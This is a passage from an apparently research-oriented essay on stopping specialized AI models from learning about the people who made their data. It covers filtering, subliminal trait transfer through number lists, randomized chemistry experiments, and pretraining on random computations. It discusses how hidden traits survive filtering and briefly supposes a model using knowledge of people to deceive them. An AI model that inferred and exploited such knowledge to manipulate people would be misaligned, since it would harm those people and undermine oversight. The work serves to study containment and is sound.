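The comments on the essay raise another problem, which is that adversarial training needs a target that varies, so that the second model has something to guess. A laboratory's identity works well because it varies from record to record, but "what humans are like" doesn't, since every record comes from the same species and we can't rerun the whole training process in worlds where humans are different. Formally, the mutual information between a model and something that never varies is zero, however much the model has learned about it.

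Every method that compares one source with another can miss habits that all the sources share. If all laboratories prefer the same few amines, or all chemists stop repeating an experiment once they like the answer, an eraser that makes the laboratories indistinguishable will not remove these habits. Yet knowledge of what people have in common may be the most useful kind for deceiving a person the model has never encountered.

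One commenter suggests having the second model answer questions about humans, using the main model's internal state. But the second model might learn the answers itself, and then its answers wouldn't be evidence of what the main model knows. Developers could prevent this by giving the second model little time or computing power, but then the main model might know a great deal about humans in a form the second model can't read. Another commenter points to designs in which an AI forgets a particular fact every time it learns it.

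One can reasonably reply that some leakage is tolerable, as Christiano allowed. If a model is left with only choice frequencies and a vague idea of which laboratory produced the data, filtering has achieved most of what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, even if much mutual information remains. Developers also need to hide people only from the model they are training, given the data it has, rather than from every possible learner. This argument fails if that model can combine harmless pieces of information into something more dangerous.

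### Working out a hidden fact

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can do this. They replaced the names of five large cities with codes such as "City 50337", then trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples, each giving the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometers away. No single example was enough to identify a city, and the examples never appeared together in the model's input. When asked which city a code stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about a coded city's food.

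Another of their experiments more closely resembles telling two laboratories apart by their success rates. They trained models on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing the two coins with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated probabilities were not very accurate, but they were enough to identify which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

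Models can also learn how reliable a source is. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which language models were trained on data that agreed with reliable sources and contradicted unreliable ones. The models then absorbed more from the reliable sources.

Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable and doubted that the models of the time could use it in ways that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, and both models are now several generations old. A better reason for doubt is that these models had already learned about Paris from ordinary text and only had to connect the city to a code. A model trained purely on chemistry could infer that one laboratory reports unusually high yields, but it would have a much harder time inferring that its director is anxious about funding.

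More recent experiments show how much a model can recover when developers filter out a subject directly. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check, then tested them on positions with a check. The models' top-ranked legal reply was the move the player had made in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing legal replies from illegal ones. In pairs of positions where one move was legal only in the first and another only in the second, the smallest filtered model ranked the legal move higher both times in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93 to 97% for ordinary models.

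In other experiments, Marosi and Antal withheld a subject from training and later restored it. In one, they cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their usual share of the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they continued training on unfiltered text, the filtered model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

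These experiments partly support Christiano's concern about stronger learners. As models improved, those trained on filtered data fell further behind on the missing subject, so filtering became more effective as long as the models weren't later trained on that subject. But better models also needed less data to catch up. A chemistry model that knows little about people might therefore learn about them quickly if someone later trained it on ordinary text.

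A filter's effect also depends on what else the data contains. In *Under the Influence* (2026), removing examples of particular grammatical patterns reduced performance in larger training runs to chance or below on all but one pattern. Removing the text that supported particular facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points. A chemist's habits seem more like the facts, though this is not obvious, because they affect so many fields of a record.

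### Traits hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, looks like even stronger evidence that filtering fails. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They throw out any answer that contains anything besides numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student sometimes replies with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when they ask for its favorite animal.

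A teacher model's fondness for cats can pass to a student model through a list of numbers, but this effect has a special cause, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a chemist's hopes can't be removed from a table of yields. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. If the teacher and the student began as the same model, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's internal numbers toward the teacher's, on average, whatever the outputs are about.

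The teacher is the starting model with a small change to its weights, and that change affects everything it writes, including its numbers. A student that starts from the same model can learn to imitate those numbers through a similar change to its own weights. Because the same weights also control what the student says about animals, it picks up the teacher's preference too.

A chemist and a chemistry model have no common starting point. The differences between chemists don't correspond to small changes in the model, so imitating a chemist's data doesn't move the model toward the chemist's other opinions. The model can learn about the chemist only from patterns that help it predict the records. The theorem might apply if an AI system chose the experiments and developers then used the results to train a copy of the model that system started from.

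Even between similar models, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the standing instructions, such as a sentence giving the model's name. When training and testing used the same instructions, one student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the test had no instructions, the figure never rose above 13.1%.

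These experiments show how hard it is to find every trace of a trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, looked for the digit or symbol that a teacher with some trait used too often, banned it, and had the teacher write new lists. In 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format, another digit or symbol then stood out. Their widest ban still left a quarter of the trait's transfer to a student. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) ignored the first place in each example where the teacher's choice differed from what the untrained student would have written. With 60,000 examples, this reduced the measure of the trait only from 8.5 to 7.1.

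A chemist's habits are probably spread across many fields of a record in the same way, but filtering finished records has one advantage. Kim and Choi's teacher wrote new lists after every ban, so the trait could move somewhere else. Deleting a column from an old dataset leaves the existing clues in the other columns but doesn't add new ones.

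## Random experiments and data generated without human selection

Filtering and reweighting apply to experiments that people have already chosen. Developers who can run new experiments could instead choose them at random. In a randomized design, people set the range of options and the probability of each, and a random number generator picks among them.

### What random choice removes

If a coin flip decides between options A and B, the choice doesn't depend on the batch of starting material, so the hidden fact *Z* is equally likely to be true after either one. Then *p(z|x)* equals *p(z)*, and the formulas for a chosen experiment and an imposed one give the same answer. Distinguishing the expert from the novice no longer helps a model predict the result.

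The choice term doesn't get smaller when experiments are chosen at random. In the drying-salt example, predicting the chemists' choice of salt took 0.72 bits per record, while predicting a fair coin flip takes 1 bit. But once a model has learned that the odds are even, it can't reduce that 1 bit by learning about anyone.

*Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects* (Rubin, 1978) states that the ways in which people select subjects, assign treatments and record data matter to a Bayesian analysis unless they are "known probabilistic functions of recorded values". A coin flip meets this condition because its probabilities are known and don't depend on anything else.

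People can still spoil a randomized design by overriding it. Suppose the expert follows the coin half the time and their own judgment the other half, without recording which. They will succeed 62% of the time instead of 50%, so knowing who ran the experiment again helps predict the result.

### Sparing readers from modeling the experimenter

The statistician Ronald Fisher, who did much to make randomization standard, also wanted it because it lets an experimenter calculate how often chance alone would produce a result, without any theory of how the experimental units differ. Suppose a chemist has eight batches and randomly picks four to receive a new catalyst. There are 70 ways to pick the four, so if the catalyst does nothing, the treated batches will have the four highest yields only 1.4% of the time. Leavitt (2023), in *Randomization-based, Bayesian inference of causal effects*, likewise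 attributes the special credibility of randomized experiments to their known assignment process.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective*, point out that Fisher's calculation depends on sets that could have been drawn at random but weren't. Bayesians reject that kind of reasoning, as they did in the argument over stopping rules. A Bayesian who works alone seems to have no reason to randomize. Ghosh (2005), in *Role of Randomization in Bayesian Analysis*, quotes the statistician Basu: "The mere artifact of randomization cannot generate any information that is not there already."

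Leonard Savage thought this had to be incomplete. He suspected that the need for randomization came from "the imperfection of actual people" and from the fact that an investigation usually concerns more than one person. Kadane and Seidenfeld accordingly distinguish between experiments done to learn and experiments done to prove something. Someone who runs an experiment to learn knows why they chose it, but an experiment done to prove something has to convince people who don't know, and would wonder why, for example, a doctor gave a new drug to these patients and not to others.

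According to the passage that Ghosh quotes, it seems natural for science that an analysis should not require "a judgement of the motivation of the experimenter". Any design that runs on "automatic pilot" once it has started, including randomization, meets this requirement. In *Optimal Bayesian Randomization*, Berry and Kadane (1997) went further and constructed a model in which randomizing is strictly the best choice. The model's most important feature is that several parties make different decisions and see different data.

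Like the reader who has to be convinced, a model trained on other people's data doesn't have access to the chemist's reasons for choosing each experiment, but it can lower its loss by inferring them. Under a randomized design, there are no such reasons to infer for any particular experiment.

The alternatives to randomization are less useful for this purpose. Ghosh describes a medical trial design by Kadane and Sedransk that researchers used at Johns Hopkins. A few experts on a disease first state which treatment they would prefer for patients with given diagnostic measurements. The trial then gives each new patient one of the experts' preferred treatments, picked at random, so nobody receives a treatment that every expert would have rejected. The design is ignorable because the assignment depends only on recorded measurements and chance. But a generative model could predict the treatments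 much better by learning the experts' opinions. An ignorable design therefore protects the result term but can leave plenty of human judgment in the choice term.

### The Haverford experiments

Jia and colleagues compared random choices with human ones in the laboratory. Their notebooks contained 557 attempts by three students, over three years, to make vanadium borates, crystals that form around an amine in hot water. Almost all the attempts were at pH 8, the value in the literature.

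For the random experiments, the team picked 55 amines that major suppliers sell in 5-gram quantities. Of these, 27 were popular in published crystal structures, 16 were unpopular and 12 had never appeared. Popular and unpopular amines cost about the same. For each amine, a computer drew ten random combinations of pH and amount of amine. Everything else stayed fixed, including the masses of the other ingredients and the heating (24 hours at 90 °C).

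The students ran 548 of these reactions. They graded each one from 1, for no solid, to 4, for single crystals larger than about 0.01 millimeters, big enough to determine the structure by X-ray diffraction. They didn't know which amines were popular.

At least one reaction got the top grade for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). If popularity made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in the same direction about 26% of the time. Individual reactions were also about equally likely to get each grade whether or not the amine was popular. With so few amines, the popular ones could still have a modest advantage, but it would be much smaller than their popularity suggests. *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist*, the team's informal account of the work, concludes that chemists tend to "follow the crowd" for no good chemical reason.

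Jia and colleagues then asked whether human-chosen or random reactions were better for training a model to predict whether a reaction would succeed. They kept only the 37 amines that appeared in both collections, which left 467 human-chosen reactions and 370 random ones. They tested the models on 110 new reactions, ten for each of 11 amines in neither training set. The best model trained on the random reactions was right 79% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.80. The best model trained on the human-chosen reactions was right 69% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.64, although it had more training data.

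The models differed most in how many successes they missed. Of the 110 test reactions, 41 succeeded. The random-data model identified 85% of these and the human-data model 46%. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions, and each time the human-data model predicted failure. It was right 7 times and the random-data model was right 16 times. (That is a net gain of nine correct answers, or 8 percentage points, slightly less than the reported difference of 10.)

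### Why the random data did better

The team drew the conditions for the test reactions at random, in the same way as for the random training set. Models generally do better on data that resembles their training data, so a test on reactions that chemists had picked might have favored the other model.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the type of model. Jia and colleagues tried seven types and, for each training set, reported the one that did best on the test reactions.

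| Type of model | Accuracy, human-chosen data | Accuracy, random data | AUROC, human-chosen data | AUROC, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearest neighbors | 69% | 71% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Five nearest neighbors | 51% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Naive Bayes | 63% | 57% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Random forest | 51% | 61% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 44% | 59% | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Linear support vector machine | 53% | 49% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
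| Decision tree | 50% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.48 |

A nearest-neighbor model predicts a reaction's outcome from the outcomes of the most similar reactions in its training data. With two neighbors, the random data has hardly any advantage, and the human-chosen data gives the higher accuracy in three of the seven rows. Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time, and only three of these 14 models clearly beat that. The random data has the higher AUROC in six rows, so its advantage is probably real, but the headline figures make it look more consistent than it is.

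Jia and colleagues attribute the advantage to coverage. The random reactions were more spread out, and the test reactions tended to have closer neighbors among them. A model trained on reactions at pH 8 can't learn much about pH 4. Coverage has little to do with what the choices reveal about the chemists. A non-random, evenly spaced grid would also have given good coverage. And if someone drew random experiments from a very narrow range, the choices would reveal nothing about the results, but coverage would be poor.

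The team also generated 10,000 random reactions for each of the 11 test amines and ran some of those on which the models disagreed. For two amines, each model predicted some successes that the other didn't. The human-data model was right in 16 of 20 of these reactions and the random-data model in 12 of 20. For six other amines, only the random-data model made such predictions, and 26 of the 60 tested came true, with at least one success for every amine. The human-data model was therefore at least as reliable when it alone predicted a success, but it did so much less often.

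The team suggests that the human-data model's pessimistic predictions reflect the chemists' aversion to loss. But the cause may simply be how the software handled ties. The model used two neighbors, so one success and one failure made a tie. If the software counted ties as failures, the model would have predicted success only when both neighbors had succeeded.

Nobody tested either model for knowledge of chemists. Neither had much chance to learn about them, because both were given the reaction's description and predicted only its outcome, and a nearest-neighbor model just looks up old reactions. The study is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to what works and that random experiments can make useful training data. It contains no evidence that models trained on random data learn less about people, a conclusion that rests on the mathematics.

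Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, told Chemistry World that it was unclear how the results might apply to problems less continuous than crystal growth, such as the search for new types of reaction. Chemists can use a random number generator to choose a pH, but they can't easily use one to choose a reaction that nobody has thought of.

### The choices that remain

Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, argued in the same article that the team may have "traded one form of bias for another", because it still had to specify the probabilities. People made several decisions before the first random draw.

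| What people decided | The Haverford decision | Term of the loss it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of options | 55 amines that are easy to buy | Choice |
| Ranges | pH from 1 to 8.49, amine from 0.5 to 10 millimoles | Choice |
| Odds within the ranges | Highest at pH 8 and 5 millimoles | Choice |
| Outcome scale | Four grades, the top one for crystals that suit X-ray diffraction | Result |
| Question | Whether crystals form | Both |

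Some of the limits have physical reasons. In alkaline conditions, for example, the amine doesn't pick up the hydrogen ion it needs. But Jia and colleagues put the peaks at the usual values in the literature so that the experiments would concentrate where chemists were likely to have looked. Even the random draws therefore slightly reflect chemists' habits.

The team drew each pH from a distribution that rises in a straight line from pH 1 to pH 8 and then falls to zero at 8.49, and rounded the result to a whole number. A model that assigns equal probability to the eight possible values has a loss of 3 bits on the pH. A model that has learned the true distribution has an average loss of 2.67 bits, a third of a bit less per reaction. To do this, it only has to learn the distribution's lowest value, peak and highest value.

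Those three numbers are all a model can learn from the choice of pH, and they would be the same after a million reactions. The list of amines is longer but also fixed. If the chemists had picked their 55 amines from a catalog of 10,000, the list would contain about 490 bits, which a model could learn once. When people choose every experiment themselves, new records can keep adding information about them, because new people arrive and others change their minds.

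Even a small trace of human selection can reveal something about the experimenters. Someone who read the results of a random screen of 500 painkillers could reasonably conclude that whoever ordered the screen can feel pain. A narrow chemistry model probably wouldn't infer this, but a system that already knew a lot about the world might.

Randomizing experiments does not eliminate differences in recording habits or selective reporting either. The Haverford team published its failures along with its successes, but some students may still have graded crystals more generously than others.

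### Exhaustive screens and automated laboratories

A laboratory can also avoid choosing among experiments by running all of them. Joshua Schrier and Alexander Norquist, two of the chemists behind the Haverford study, ask in *Rolling the dice again*, "what if we could just do all the reactions?" They had built a robotic system called RAPID that attempts this for a group of closely related perovskites, a family of crystals. If a laboratory runs every combination on a list, what anyone expected from an experiment doesn't affect whether it is in the dataset. The list alone is enough for a model to determine which experiments the dataset contains.

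Few lists of possible experiments are short enough to run in full. Schrier and Norquist mention syntheses with 10 or 15 variables. With five settings for each, 10 variables allow nearly 10 million different experiments and 15 allow about 30 billion. They also say that random selection isn't necessarily the best way to choose from so many, only better than relying on humans.

Most large screens therefore involve some human selection, as with the trays of reactions at Roche. Running reactions by the tray makes them faster and more uniform, but it doesn't remove the need to choose which reactions to run.

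In some automated laboratories, an algorithm picks each experiment based on the results so far. If everything the algorithm used is in the dataset, its choices are ignorable. A generative model could still lower its choice term by learning how the algorithm works, including the goal that people gave it. Coley told Chemistry World that choosing the algorithm and defining its goal "are still very much subjective tasks".

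Keeping such choices ignorable takes careful records. Ghosh quotes Rubin's warning that more involved methods of assignment require more complex recording. Handwritten notebooks often lack this detail. Schrier and Norquist admit that chemists "write down less than we observe", and they describe ESCALATE, a software platform meant to record experiments in finer detail. If a robot uses a camera image to decide what to do next and the laboratory then discards the image, the robot's choice becomes as informative about unrecorded observations as a chemist's.

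When an algorithm trained on human data chooses the experiments, the records still reflect some human preferences. Suppose a robot picks drying salts by imitating the chemists in the earlier example. It will pick magnesium sulfate 80% of the time, and a model trained on the robot's records can again save 0.28 bits per record by learning this preference. But if the robot draws each salt independently from the pooled frequencies, its records don't differ by laboratory, so the model can't improve its predictions by recognizing the laboratory. The robot also never saw the small trial that turned the right color the day before, so its choice gives the model no unrecorded information about the batch.

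The Haverford models show how such a robot would pass on human habits. If it had run only the reactions that the human-data model expected to succeed, it would have missed many that worked. For six of the amines, it would have skipped all 60 follow-up reactions that only the random-data model predicted would succeed, and 26 of those worked. The new dataset would have had the same gaps as the old notebooks, and a model trained on it could learn those gaps without seeing any human's records. A general language model that picks experiments could pass on much more than frequencies, since it has read a great deal about what chemists want.

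A laboratory can limit the damage by having the algorithm pick experiments at random, with recorded probabilities. Rubin's condition then holds, and developers can reweight the records, but this works poorly if the probabilities are too lopsided. Ghosh retells Basu's story of a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, a typical one, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random choice, giving Sambo a probability of 99/100 and each of the others 1/4900. When the draw picks Sambo, the standard formula divides his weight by 99/100, so the estimate for the whole herd is barely more than the weight of one elephant. Similarly, an algorithm that picks its favorite experiment 99% of the time satisfies the theory, but its reweighted records can give very poor estimates.

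### Inputs that other makers would have used

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed the strictest standard in *Side-channels* (2022). He argued that developers can keep a specialized AI from learning particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry by training it only on inputs that would be just as likely in another universe, where the AI's builders were "octopus minds made of organosilicon" and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and incorrect theory of the atom.

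If an input is equally likely whoever made the system and whatever their world is like, seeing it gives no evidence about the makers or their world. The input has no mutual information with the makers. Comparing humans with the imaginary octopuses can reveal a trace that every human laboratory shares, which comparing laboratories with each other cannot.

Dalrymple's best example is self-play in the board game Go, where a program plays against itself and learns from the outcomes without seeing any human games. His other example is a simulator of Newtonian physics with semi-rigid objects of randomly generated shapes. He considers the simulator riskier but more useful for engineering.

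Even Go doesn't meet the standard perfectly, since people invented the rules and chose a 19-by-19 board. But the rules contain little information, and it is hard to see how anyone could use that information to manipulate a person.

The Haverford data fails the test for two reasons. The set of amines reflects what human suppliers sell, and the crystals reflect how real atoms behave, which would be different in a Bohr universe. The second problem applies to every real chemistry dataset, even if the laboratory picks its experiments at random. Randomization is meant to remove information about the people choosing the experiments while keeping information about nature. This standard excludes both kinds of information, because Dalrymple also wanted to keep a system from learning facts, such as those of virology, that it could use to harm people.

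One objection to hiding both is that hardly any useful engineering task would be the same in a universe with different physics. Suppose someone wants an AI to design a faster computer chip. The AI would need detailed knowledge of existing factories, available tools and compiler behavior, and someone would have to describe what counts as a working chip. To get the chip made, the AI might also have to buy land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. At most, a few narrow parts of the job would stay the same, such as an abstract optimization problem. Dalrymple himself calls this a real tradeoff.

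The objection is strong if the AI must do the whole job, but weaker if people can do the parts that involve other people and leave the abstract parts to the AI. The value of those abstract parts depends on the field, since they would be most of the work in pure mathematics and very little of it in drug discovery.

### Training on random computations

Developers who accept Dalrymple's standard need a large supply of data that no one selected and that isn't about our world. Random characters would qualify, but a model can learn nothing from them. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passes random characters through a neural network with random weights. The output contains patterns, such as characters that keep recurring, because a computation produced it. Bloem feeds some of the output through more random networks to create richer patterns, then trains an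 ordinary language-model architecture to predict the results.

Patterns peculiar to one random network average out over training, while patterns that many computations share remain. One shared pattern is that a character common at the start of a sequence is usually common at the end. Bloem tested the trained models on six simple, unseen datasets. Guessing at random among 256 possible characters gives a loss of 8 bits per character. The models did better than that on all six datasets, and larger models did better still. This preparation also made further training on real data faster and improved generalization.

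A simple bound is part of the justification. Suppose a random process uses a certain kind of generator with probability 1/1024, and a real dataset comes from a generator of that kind. An ideal predictor of the random process will then have at most 10 bits more total loss on that dataset than a predictor given the generator from the start, however long the dataset is. Real models are far from ideal, and the extra loss can be enormous for a complicated generator.

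The bound also covers human-made data. A good general predictor starts with no information about people, but it is built to learn any regularities in its input. Given a hundred records from one laboratory, it can learn that laboratory's habits. Clean training data therefore removes a model's prior information about people, but the model can still learn about them from its input.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed random process with one that adapts. One model writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a second model learns to predict their output. The first model gets more reward for programs that extend what the second has recently been learning, so trivial programs and pure noise get little reward. Both models start with random weights.

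As the researchers used more computing power, the learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, although it never trained on any of them. Sampling programs at random from the same language improved the learner far more slowly. The writer produced programs that output the Fibonacci numbers by round 512 of training, whereas random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. The learner also learned to work out simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from a few examples in its input. All the models were small, with fewer than 25 million parameters.

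Cowsik and colleagues explain these results by dividing what a model can learn into two parts:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*c^β + *C*/*D*u^γ

Here *L* is the loss, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and *N* is the size of the model. *D*u is the amount of universal structure in the training data, such as copying and nesting, which appears in data from many sources. *D*c is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts about a particular world. The remaining symbols are constants. Self-play can increase *D*u without limit but adds nothing to *D*c, so the loss levels off at a higher value than it would with natural data.

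Chemists' preference for magnesium sulfate and the fact that magnesium sulfate absorbs water are both contingent information. A model trained this way can't learn which chemist ran a reaction or whether the reaction works. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a world have to come from interacting with it.

Human choices also influenced their procedure slightly. They tuned settings such as the learning rate by checking which values gave the lowest loss on web text and DNA, and they tried several rewards for the writer before settling on one. These choices pass on very little information. Picking the best of 1,000 combinations of settings, for example, would convey at most 10 bits about the text and the DNA.

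Researchers disagree about whether such training is worth the computing power it uses. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of artificial data as a first stage before training on ordinary text. These included nested brackets and the output of neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that a random network repeatedly updates. With the same total computing power, training on artificial data first never gave a lower loss on text than training only on text. This held even when only 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) were available and the text-only model had to train on them repeatedly.

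Stern and colleagues also reproduced an earlier result in which training on data from cellular automata improved perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 5.4%. Most of this advantage depended on how the researchers set the model's internal numbers before training. With better starting values, the model trained without the artificial data improved more, and the gap closed. When the artificial data was added without reducing the amount of text, it helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text but no longer helped at 1 billion.

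Artificial data does worse than human text, but that matters less to developers who want to keep a model from learning about people, because they can't use human text. They would want to know whether training on random computations first improves a chemistry model. The results with extra computing power are mildly encouraging, because chemistry datasets are small. A million reactions at 100 tokens each come to 100 million tokens, which is in the range where the extra stage helped with text. However, Stern and colleagues also found that models lost what they had learned from the artificial data once they started training on text.

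The second stage needs real reactions, which a person or a process has to select. If they come from patents, training on them rewards the model for learning about the people who wrote the patents, no matter how little it knew about people at the start.
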